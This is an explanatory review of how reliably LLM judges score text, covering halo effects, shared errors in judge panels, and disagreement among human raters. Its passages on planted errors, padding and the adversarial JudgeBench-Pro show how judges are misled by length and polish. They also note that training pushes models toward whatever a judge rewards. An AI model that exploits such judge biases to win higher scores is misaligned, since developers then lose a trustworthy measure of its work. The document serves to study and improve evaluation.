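Researchers test whether a judge relies on surface features by planting an error in a well-written text, or by changing a text's presentation but not its facts. To test for a halo effect, they worsen one quality of a text and see whether the scores for the others fall too.

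### Agreement without fact-checking

A judge that never checks a fact can still agree with people about factuality. Suppose it simply reports its clarity score $s$ a second time under the heading of factuality. Let $c$ and $f$ be the human scores for clarity and factuality. If the judge's errors about clarity are unrelated to either quality, then

$$r(s, f) = r(s, c) \times r(c, f)$$

where $r$ is the correlation. If the judge correlates with people at 0.80 on clarity, and clarity and factuality correlate at 0.60 in the test texts, it will reach 0.48 on factuality. If every text comes from a fluent model, clarity may say little about accuracy. With a correlation of 0.10 between the two qualities, the same judge falls to 0.08.

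Test sets that mix strong and weak writers can therefore hide the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a clear case in LFQA, a dataset of human-rated answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A predictor that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer matched 68.1 percent of the human ratings. The judges they tested matched between 65.0 and 71.7 percent. None was significantly better or worse than the predictor, so these agreement rates don't show whether the judges read the answers carefully.

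Human graders make the same substitution. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) describes a 2010 study by Rezaei and Lovorn in which the mechanics of students' writing influenced graders more than its content did, even when the graders used a rubric.

### Planting errors in good answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, started with 2,092 questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a second version with one planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges had to pick the version without the error.

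Most of the judges were right more than 90 percent of the time on most kinds of error, so good writing doesn't generally keep a judge from noticing a mistake. But this task is easier than scoring a single answer, because the judge also sees the correct version and the planted error is meant to be the only difference that matters.

The judges did much worse on 139 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten both answers to make the error harder to spot. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the sound answer, where guessing would give about 50%.

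| Judge | All 139 pairs | Invented fact (39 pairs) | Missing qualification (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 | 71.8 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 | 76.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 26.9 | 51.7 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 26.9 percent on invented facts, well below chance, with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 38. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored about 50, so something about the false answers must have led GPT-4o-mini to choose them. The planted error was an extra, specific claim, such as a made-up mechanism, which may have made the answer look more thorough. Leaving out a qualification instead makes an answer shorter and more definite. Five of the seven judges scored below 40 percent on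 those pairs, though with only 30 pairs most of the intervals include 50.

To test presentation separately, Li and colleagues made two new versions of each pair: a polished version in a more formal style, and a padded version in which the flawed answer was about twice as long. On 245 difficult items, Llama-3.3-70B judged both the plain and polished versions correctly 73.9 percent of the time, but both the plain and padded versions only 32.2 percent of the time. Padding therefore turned a right verdict into a wrong one on at least 41 percent of these items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7 percent on both measures. The researchers had selected items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong, so padding would cause fewer errors on ordinary pairs.

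JudgeBench-Pro is an adversarial counterpart to JudgeBench whose pairs contain features added to bias judges. On knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 84.8 percent on the original benchmark and 67.1 percent on the adversarial one. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 73.1 to 29.7 percent. A judge can do well on ordinary text and still be easy to mislead. This is a particular risk when the judge is used in training, because training pushes the model toward whatever the judge rewards.

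All seven judges date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may be harder to fool. The exact scores depend on which model writes the errors. When Claude rather than GPT-4o planted them, the judges' accuracy was up to 40 points lower, although their ranking stayed much the same on most kinds of error.

To score factuality on a scale, a judge has to detect errors and give lower scores to answers with more of them. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested this by adding increasing amounts of factual error to 100 answers and checking whether the scores fell as the error increased. LLM judges' scores tracked the amount of error less closely than those from RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring generated answers.

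### Making judges state what they know first

Song, Zheng and Xu (March 2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges often agree because they reward the same surface features. In their study, 32 models responded to 100 writing tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored each response from 1 to 10 on criteria written for the task. Repeating this at 11 temperature settings gave 105,600 evaluations.

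The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99, but their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72. Some of that gap is expected, because averaging over 100 tasks cancels much of a judge's random error. The lower agreement on individual responses still matters for training, where a judge's score for each response becomes the reward.

The paper's main example is an investor pitch for an education company in China. According to the paper, the pitch projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring for schoolchildren. China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021, but the paper reports that judges gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections.

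Song and colleagues then had the judges use a four-step method they call MERG. Each judge wrote down relevant information about the subject and type of document, listed biases it might have, wrote its own rubric for the task, and then scored the response. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

The example is less clear-cut than it seems, because in the detailed comments that the paper prints, Claude and GPT-5.1 describe the company as offering vocational education, not school tutoring. They complained that the pitch never explained how the 2021 rules affected the company. They also noticed that its figures for revenue per user contradicted each other. The contradiction is better evidence of polish hiding a flaw, because a judge can find it without knowing Chinese law.

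Across the tasks, agreement between judges fell when they used the four steps. The average correlation dropped from 0.643 to 0.426 for responses by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.667 to 0.529 for those by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement came largely from shared surface features, because if the judges had agreed about substance, evaluating it more carefully should not have reduced their agreement.

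But the four steps changed more than the judges' use of knowledge, because each judge also wrote its own rubric. One might have scored a pitch on its legal risks while another scored its persuasiveness. A further experiment suggests that this mattered a great deal. When judges wrote their rubrics independently, their scores for Qwen3-235B's responses correlated at 0.254. When the researchers fixed the names of five dimensions (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and let each judge write its own criteria for them, the correlation was 0.702. That is about the same as with the ordinary checklist, so much of the fall may have come from judges scoring different things. For DeepSeek-R1, the fixed names raised the correlation from 0.224 to 0.543, still below the original 0.643.

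The extra steps could also have added noise. Song and colleagues reply that noise would lower agreement in every domain, but agreement rose by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic ones, where professional standards are well established. It fell by 0.06 on literature. Their argument depends on these changes being reliable, and each domain had only 12 to 19 tasks. With 16 texts, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.84. Averaging over several pairs of judges narrows this interval, but probably not enough to determine whether the extra steps added noise.

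The domain results are also hard to reconcile with the overall one. The changes reported for individual domains range from −0.06 to +0.27, but the overall correlation fell by 0.18 at the same temperature setting. Pooling texts from different domains can produce such a mismatch, but the paper doesn't explain it.

Judges also agreed less on responses from models with higher average scores (correlation −0.513). Song and colleagues suggest that surface features are enough to identify bad writing but not to separate good from very good. The same pattern would appear if the better models' responses varied less in quality.

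The study has no human scores, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't establish which set of verdicts was more accurate. But its individual cases show that judges can find serious faults after stating what they know. All three judges gave a financial report between 4.5 and 4.7 because it contained invented overseas sales figures. In another case, Claude gave 3.0 to a detailed outline submitted in place of a story, while Gemini gave it 9.7. These cases make the surface-feature explanation plausible, but only human scores or planted errors could show how much of the judges' agreement it accounts for.

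### One impression, many scores

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that when people rated the same man on separate traits such as intelligence, industry and technical skill, the ratings were suspiciously similar. He concluded that raters thought of the man as generally good or generally inferior, and let that feeling influence each rating.

Humphry and Heldsinger investigated what looked like the same effect in a state writing test in Western Australia. About 200 trained raters marked around 87,000 children's stories on nine criteria, most of them on a scale from 0 to 7. Total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, because raters often gave a story nearly all 1s, all 2s or all 3s. About 55 percent of the children got the same mark on at least seven of the nine criteria.

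The researchers expected an overall impression to be causing the bunching, so they had each rater mark only one criterion, without seeing anyone else's marks, but the bunching remained. They then rewrote descriptions that overlapped between criteria, such as "two or more events in sequence" and "two or more connected ideas", which helped a little. Finally, they gave each criterion only as many levels as raters could tell apart, such as seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The bunching disappeared and did not return for three years.

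They concluded that the grid layout of the rubric, with the same number of levels for every criterion, was the main cause. The final result is less decisive than it looks, because scores can't bunch at multiples of nine in the same way once the criteria have different scales. The experiment with one criterion per rater is stronger evidence that similar scores don't always come from an overall impression. Many rubrics for LLM judges have the same grid layout, with every dimension scored from 1 to 5.

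Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that LLM judges gave extremely similar scores on different criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. Four judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the average rank correlation was above 0.93, so a developer would have learned little from the correctness score that the style score didn't already show.

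They also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the five criteria, using the model

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on answer $i$, $f_{ij}$ is its score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight the judge appears to give that criterion, and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. Even with curved relationships and interactions added, the criteria explained 74 percent of the variation for GPT-4o-mini but only about 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off.

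These two findings are somewhat at odds. If a single impression had filled in every score, the overall verdict should have been easy to predict from the criteria scores. DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts were not, so they must have been quite noisy or depended on considerations outside the rubric. All four judges are small or old by current standards.

Bhat and Varma report the opposite result in *What makes the whole?*, presented at ICML 2026. They tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. Scores for individual attributes explained 75.5 to 93.4 percent of the variation in overall scores. That could mean the judges assess each attribute and then combine the results, but a halo effect would produce the same figures, because attribute scores that copy an overall impression also predict the overall score.

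Two further results suggest that the judges weren't combining separate assessments the way people do. When Bhat and Varma ranked the attributes by their apparent weight in the overall score, the models' order was almost unrelated to people's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. They also damaged one attribute of a text at a time. Even when an attribute's score predicted the overall score, the overall score sometimes didn't respond properly to damage to that attribute.

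Rubric structure explained 17 times as much of the variation in this behaviour as the choice of model did. This fits the Australian finding that layout can matter more than the rater.

According to *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025), Hu and colleagues (2024) also altered texts in ways meant to affect only one criterion, and found that LLM judges often confused criteria despite explicit instructions. For example, a judge might lower its fluency score when only a fact had changed.

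Terentowicz and colleagues tested whether a judge's score follows from the errors it lists. Three open models listed the errors in a text, rated how serious each one was, and then gave a score. The researchers inserted an entry into the list describing a critical error that ran through the whole text and completely compromised its quality. Depending on the model and dataset, this changed the score in only 19 to 71 percent of cases.

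Some of those texts already had the lowest possible score, and a good judge might reasonably ignore a complaint that the text doesn't support. But the judges were also inconsistent about their own complaints, sometimes giving a lower score when genuine entries were removed from the list. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a detailed list of factual errors explains the factuality score that follows it.

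### Comparing the halo in judges and people

Scores on different criteria can correlate highly without a halo effect, because the qualities themselves often go together. A student who organises an essay well is also likely to use good grammar, so even a perfect rater's scores would correlate. Feuer and colleagues' figure of 0.93 is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly human scores for the same answers would correlate.

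Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made that comparison for student essays. The method predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then examines the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If there is a halo effect, an essay that scores higher than predicted on one criterion should also score higher than predicted on the others, so these differences will correlate across criteria.

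On two sets of English essays, where judges and trained human raters had scored the same traits, the results were:

| Essay set | Median LLM judge | Range of LLM judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set, and most showed less than either rater. This reversed the result of the study's original, preregistered comparison, which set judges' scores for Portuguese essays against human scores for English ones. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison came after the first result was known. The measure also depends on which raters are included, and the same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed without the judges.

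The best current evidence is that LLM judges have a halo effect, but no stronger than people's. There could still be a serious problem with factuality, which was not one of the traits scored in these essays. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect for the cheaper judges, so at least part of it comes from scoring all the criteria together.

A halo in the human reference can hide the same halo in a judge. Rao and Callison-Burch note that in HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated chatbot replies, scores for correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94. Correct replies are usually more helpful, so some correlation is expected, but one this high leaves little room for replies that sound helpful but are wrong. If the raters marked the headache answer as correct because it seemed helpful, a judge that did the same would get credit for agreeing with them. Measuring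 factuality properly requires a human reference from people who checked the facts.

### Why a panel vote doesn't remove shared errors

If judges made mistakes independently, a developer could reduce errors by taking a majority vote among several of them. Three such judges, each wrong on 20 percent of items, would produce a wrong majority on $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3$, or 10.4 percent. If all three were wrong on the same items, the majority would still be wrong on 20 percent.

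Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much the errors of JEV, the decision model that writes no reasoning, overlap with those of inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The comparison covered about 5,000 judgments of single criteria. For each JEV error, they counted how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict. They estimated the overlap expected from independent errors using each judge's rate of giving that verdict on other items with the same criterion and correct label.

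The clearest result comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbot replies to health questions. On JEV's 12 most confident errors there, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 32 times out of 36, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent. Incorrect labels are an unlikely explanation, because the physicians who labelled the replies were unanimous on 11 of the 12. On the seven datasets with graded scales, the judges repeated 96.0 percent of JEV's most confident errors, compared with 50.3 percent expected. But human raters disagreed on many of those items, so some of the supposed errors may be matters of opinion.

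These cases were chosen to be extreme. Across all of JEV's errors on the graded datasets, the LLM judges repeated the error 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six datasets and 9 points more often on the seventh. On HealthBench, the judges' errors overlapped less with those of a second decision model, from Perplexity. They repeated 44.4 percent of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8 percent.

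Shared errors limit what a majority vote can correct. Suppose JEV is confidently wrong and two LLM judges join it on a panel. The majority will be wrong if either of them repeats the error. If each did so independently at the 28 percent rate expected on HealthBench, the panel would be wrong in 48 percent of these cases. At the observed rate of 89 percent, it would be wrong in 99 percent. In the study, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best single member. More expensive models from the same three companies didn't help much either, since they repeated 94.8 percent of JEV's confident errors on the graded datasets.

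Rao and Callison-Burch found that on all seven graded datasets, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. The judges may share errors because they rely on polish or on a common overall impression. They may also have learned the same false beliefs, read a criterion too literally, or lacked rating conventions that the human raters knew. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data can't separate these explanations.

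A panel can still correct mistakes that its members don't share. In Song and colleagues' study, Gemini gave a higher score than both other judges on 90 percent of the responses it scored with the four-step method, and taking the median would remove that leniency. But three judges given only the headache answer may all accept the 6 grams, an error that a single judge could catch if it had the patient leaflet.

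## Rubric items on which people disagree

Six grams is over the limit whatever the raters believe, and anyone can check this in the patient leaflet. Some rubric items can't be checked against a reference like this. Suppose the rubric also asks whether the headache answer is "cautious enough about when to see a doctor". One doctor passes the answer, but another fails it because it mentions sudden, severe headaches only at the end. A judge that passes it agrees with the first doctor and disagrees with the second, and neither result is much evidence of how reliable the judge is.

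### When there is no stable answer to match

Near-chance agreement with human raters counts against a judge only if the raters share a view. The noise ceiling assumes that they do and that they differ only through random errors, which averaging removes. But people can also hold different settled views. If half of all doctors would always pass the caution item and half would always fail it, adding raters only brings the average closer to 50 percent, which doesn't represent any doctor's view. A judge that has to answer pass or fail will match a randomly chosen doctor half the time, however good it is.

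In some studies, human raters barely agree on any dimension. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five annotators rate five chatbots' answers about the annual reports of seven large US technology companies. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators, calculated separately for each chatbot, ranged from −0.071 to 0.125 across five dimensions, and from −0.050 to 0.101 for factual accuracy. A perfect judge could correlate at about 0.60 with the average of all five annotators if the true alpha were 0.10, but only by chance if it were zero.

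These annotators may have disagreed less than the numbers suggest. Some of the questions were matters of opinion, such as which business strategy best fits the company. The scores also fell in a narrow range, with every annotator's average for factual accuracy between 3.7 and 4.6 out of 5, which leaves little variation to agree on. Nearly all the published averages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that each annotator gave each chatbot 21 ratings per dimension, one per report, rather than the 210 that the paper describes. Still, nobody could validate a judge against these ratings.

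Human raters usually agree with each other more than this, and when they agree less, the judge also agrees less with them. In *SocialPersona*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that tailor recommendations to a user's social media posts. On 30 responses, alpha among the human raters was 0.79 for fluency, 0.71 for how concrete the recommendations were and 0.65 for how well they covered the user's interests. GPT-5.5's correlations with the average human scores were 0.76, 0.65 and 0.58, respectively. With so few responses, the correlation for coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.78, so the matching order may be luck. But the same order would be expected if the judge were equally good at all three and only the human ratings got noisier.

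### Four sources of disagreement

A developer's options for handling a contested item depend on why people disagree about it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an incomplete definition of the quality being rated from missing linguistic or cultural context, two causes that are easy to confuse. Raters can also disagree because they know or care about different things.

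| Source | Example from the headache answer | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | The rubric doesn't define "cautious enough" | A rubric that lists the symptoms the answer must mention |
| Missing context | The user didn't mention any liver disease, which can make the usual dose unsafe | A fuller question, or a rule for handling the gap |
| Unequal expertise | One rater knows the 4-gram limit and another doesn't | The limit written into the rubric, or raters who know it |
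| Different values | One rater wants more warnings, and another thinks they alarm people needlessly | No wording; a rubric can only choose a side |

Better wording can remove most of the disagreement caused by ambiguous rubric items, but it also determines what an item measures. An item against "fabrication", for example, could penalise false claims or unsupported ones. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning. Its item penalises citations, statistics and named entities that a response asserts without support, and nobody checks whether they are real. Raters can apply that definition more consistently, but an answer could fail for including a genuine statistic without support.

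Disagreements about values are harder to resolve. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* gives the example of a parent who asks, in Malayalam, which hospital department should stitch a nine-year-old's cut forehead so that it leaves little scar. According to the researchers, LLM judges favour the medically ideal advice, a plastic surgeon, while people give more weight to whether the family can reach and afford the care. The researchers picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Requiring the answer to mention affordable options would make the scores agree more closely, but it wouldn't change the mind of anyone who thought the plastic surgeon was the right advice.

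### What physicians disagreed about in HealthBench

The largest attempt to measure where disagreement comes from is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which analysed 60,896 met-or-not-met marks from 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one conversation, one chatbot reply and one of 34 rubric items. At least two physicians marked every case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent. Because 77 percent of all the marks were "met", two physicians would disagree only about 35 percent of the time by chance alone. By a rough calculation, their kappa with each other was about 0.37.

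The researchers split the variance of the marks with the model

$$y_{pc} = \mu + a_p + b_{r(c)} + e_{pc}$$

where $y_{pc}$ is 1 if physician $p$ marked case $c$ as met, $\mu$ is the average, $a_p$ is how lenient the physician is, $b_{r(c)}$ is how often physicians mark that rubric item as met, and $e_{pc}$ is everything else. The physician accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance and the rubric item for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case.

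Borgohain and Mariathas overstate how inconsistent physicians' judgment is by counting all of that 81.8 percent as inconsistency. Their model has no term for the case itself, so the figure also includes real differences between replies, such as whether they give the right advice. After a rough correction using the disagreement rate, about 60 percent of the total variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and a little over 20 percent comes from differences between cases that they agreed on. Very little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others.

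The researchers also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. The rubric item explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in disagreement. Rewriting rubrics could still help, because this figure measures only how much the 34 items differ from each other. If all of them were equally vague, it would be zero, even though rewriting every one might help a great deal. Items that used more evaluative language, as classified by three language models, produced somewhat more disagreement, but this explained only about 1 percent of it.

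Physicians disagreed about as often on cases within their specialty as on other cases. This is only weak evidence that expertise has no effect, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

Missing information had the clearest effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified 711 of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. This covers 8,526 cases:

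| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | comparison group |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the number of cases with disagreement divided by the number without. They were 0.39 when information was missing and 0.15 when nothing was uncertain, which gives the odds ratio of 2.55. In a second set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when the prompt lacked enough context (35.3 percent of cases) than when it had enough (25.8 percent), an odds ratio of 1.56.

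Real medical ambiguity made no difference to physicians' agreement, possibly because physicians know when the evidence is unsettled and can agree that a good reply should admit it. But when a prompt leaves something out, each physician may fill the gap differently. One might assume that a person asking about paracetamol is a healthy adult, while another worries about liver disease.

The effect is large in relative terms, but the type of uncertainty still explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. The reported comparison also doesn't adjust for which rubric item the physicians were applying, so harder items may account for part of the 2.55. Some of the unexplained disagreement may have no fixable cause. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. No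 HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from this kind of inconsistency.

### Three raters and five judges in eight languages

In HealthBench's own tests, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* shows that judges don't always reach that level. Its main dataset has 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Twenty-seven language models wrote the answers, and three people rated each one on three rubrics. Five LLM judges (GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored the same answers on the same rubrics.

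Task quality was whether the answer met the requirements of the task, which raters could verify. Linguistic acceptability was whether it would sound grammatical and natural to a native speaker. "Hallucinations" was a yes-or-no rating of whether it contained unsupported content. The correlations, averaged over pairs, were:

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge-human as a share of human-human |
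|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |

These figures each compare one rater with one other rater. The judges' correlation on task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when measured against the average of all three people, but comparing that with the 0.474 correlation between two individual people would wrongly put the judges ahead.

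The researchers ran a second matched comparison. They set one person's ratings aside, averaged the other two people's, and compared both the judge's ratings and the first person's with that average. They report the results as angles, which convert directly to correlations. On task quality, the correlation was about 0.49 for the judges and 0.55 for the person, though the best judge slightly outdid the person. The judges trailed by much more on hallucinations (0.29 against 0.44) and linguistic acceptability (0.25 against 0.43), and no judge matched the person on either.

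Human raters can disagree about factuality almost as much as about style. The rubric's wording may be part of the reason. The judges' prompt contained the question and the answer but no source, so it was unclear what had to support the content. The researchers class hallucinations as a subjective rubric, but with a document to check against, the results for this rubric might have been closer to those for task quality.

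#### Why low human agreement doesn't excuse the judge

On the two weaker rubrics, the judges correlated with people at only 0.24 and 0.21, which is lower than disagreement among the people can explain. The people correlated with each other at 0.36. If they shared a view and made random errors, a perfect judge would have correlated with each of them at about 0.60. If they had different outlooks, a judge with an outlook as typical as theirs would have reached about 0.36, the same as another person.

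The judges also agreed with each other about as well as the people did, so their scores weren't simply noisy and reflected something the judges had in common that the people didn't share. Averaging the five judges raised their correlation with the two-person average to about 0.41 on hallucinations and 0.38 on linguistic acceptability, still below what one person achieved. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall short. But on hallucinations the predicted shortfall is tiny, and the estimate extrapolates from only five judges, so a larger panel might well match one person there.

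The contrast between the rubrics held separately for health, money and everyday life, but it varied much more across languages. In Bengali, over all three rubrics, the judges agreed with each other far more than with people, while in Telugu they agreed with each other hardly more than with people. The data also include only one verifiable rubric, and GPT-4 is an old judge by late-2026 standards.

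In a second dataset from the same study, fourteen judges, including the newer GPT-5.5, scored answers to health questions for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.093. The published ratings don't identify who gave each one, so nobody can calculate how well the people agreed with each other. Without that figure, the low correlation could mean either that the judges failed or that the people had no common view.

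When raters disagree on a factual item, the right answer doesn't change, so developers should replace the raters or give them the leaflet before drawing conclusions about the judge.

### When one rater would accept either label

In the cases so far, each rater had one answer in mind. Guerdan and colleagues study rating indeterminacy, where a rater finds several labels reasonable but has to choose one. Two people who both think a comment could fairly be called toxic or not toxic may then give opposite labels and appear to disagree, although they hold the same view.

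An invented example shows how this can make the better judge look worse. Of 100 comments, 40 are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly not, and 30 could reasonably get either label. When people have to choose, they label those 30 "not toxic". Judge A identifies the same comments as toxic, not toxic, or ambiguous as people do, but it labels the ambiguous 30 "toxic" when it has to choose, so its labels match theirs on 70 comments. Judge B treats every comment as having one clear label. It labels the ambiguous 30 "not toxic" and mislabels 10 of the clearly toxic comments, so its labels match people's on 90.

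A developer would choose Judge B based on these scores. Suppose the developer then uses it to remove any comment that could reasonably be called toxic. People would remove 70 comments. Judge B would find 30, while Judge A would find all 70 if asked for every label that applies.

When raters must choose one label, adding more raters doesn't reveal how many would also accept the other. Suppose 60 percent choose "toxic". That could mean that all 60 percent are certain, or that 30 percent of raters are certain the text is toxic, 10 percent are certain it isn't, and the other 60 percent accept both labels and split evenly between them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the full set of views can be recovered only if the task has a label for each combination of acceptable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable.

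They then tested eight judges on 11 tasks, including factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. Each judge rated every text ten times in each of two formats, one asking for a single label and the other for all labels that applied. The judges handled uncertain cases very differently. On the fluency of summaries, the chance that a judge that had chosen the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges.

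On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers used single labels. When they allowed several labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30 percent less consistent with people's. But the datasets contained only single human labels, so the researchers simulated which other labels people would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions, using the same rate for every text in a task. The experiment shows that single labels can produce a badly wrong ranking of judges. How often that happens depends on how real raters handle uncertain texts, which the study didn't measure.

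### Predicting the spread, allowing several labels or dropping the item

When people disagree on an item because of its wording, the obvious first step is to rewrite it. If they still disagree, a developer has three main options.

The first is to ask the judge to predict how human ratings will be distributed. One way to score the prediction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(h \,\|\, j) = \sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

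where $h_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$ and $j_k$ is the share the judge predicted. It is 0 for a perfect prediction. If people split 70 to 30, a prediction of 60 to 40 scores 0.02, while a nearly certain 99 to 1 scores 0.78. In Guerdan and colleagues' tests, this was often the best measure when only single labels were available.

Predicting the spread of ratings requires many ratings per item, though. If 70 percent of physicians would mark an item as met, two chosen at random will agree 58 percent of the time, and when they do, the item will look uncontested. About 94 percent of the HealthBench cases have exactly two graders. Predicting the spread is also a poor fit for factual items, because it rewards a judge for reproducing people's mistakes. If 30 percent of raters believed 6 grams was safe, a judge would score best by assigning 30 percent to that belief.

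Allowing several correct labels avoids the second problem only if the raters know the facts, but it records uncertainty that a forced choice hides. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" where possible, and otherwise asking raters to select every label they find reasonable. This takes raters more effort. A developer who already has single labels may not need to relabel everything, because in the simulations, collecting both single-label and select-all ratings for 100 texts worked almost as well as having the full data.

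The third option is to drop items that can't be scored consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this without any human ratings. At least three LLM judges apply each rubric item to a set of outputs, and the item gets a measurability score of

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{agree}}$ is the number of outputs on which all the judges agreed, out of $n_{\text{total}}$. An item with unanimous verdicts on 9 of 10 outputs scores 0.83, and one with 7 of 10 scores 0.67. At the strictest threshold, 0.80, only the first would stay. The judges then decide each remaining item by majority vote.

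On legal tasks with human labels, this filtering raised the kappa between the judges' majority and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Chen and colleagues don't report how many legal items the threshold kept. On two sets of financial tasks, the same threshold removed more than half of the items, keeping 286 of 624 in one set and 81 of 195 in the other. Agreement also rose on the financial tasks, but it was measured against another language model.

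Agreement among judges is a rough guide to whether people will agree with them. The correlation between an item's measurability and judge-human agreement was only 0.127 on the legal tasks, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial tasks, where a model supplied the reference. The filter also keeps any item on which all the judges make the same mistake. Before filtering, the judges passed 55.6 to 62.9 percent of the legal items while people passed 47.1 percent, and filtering did not fully remove this mismatch.

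The more basic objection is that dropping contested items changes what the rubric measures. If the headache rubric loses "cautious enough about when to see a doctor" and keeps the dose and the format, its total score will be more reproducible, but it will no longer cover whether the answer sends the right people to a doctor. Training on that score wouldn't reward a model for improving on this. In the HealthBench subset, removing every case on which physicians disagreed would discard 28 percent of the cases with missing information and about 13 percent of the rest. Real patients often leave things out, so the remaining cases would be less like the questions a medical chatbot gets.

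A developer can keep the contested items and report them separately, showing how human raters split on each one. That still requires several human ratings per item. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the rubric item. Given one case with disagreement and one without, their model picked out the one with disagreement only 58 percent of the time.

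## What better prompts change

When a judge does badly on one dimension, rewriting its prompt is usually the easiest thing to try. A new prompt can clarify a vague rubric item, keep the judge's assessment of one quality from affecting its score for another, or get it to use facts from its training. But if the judge needs a patient leaflet that it wasn't given, the developer has to add the leaflet too.

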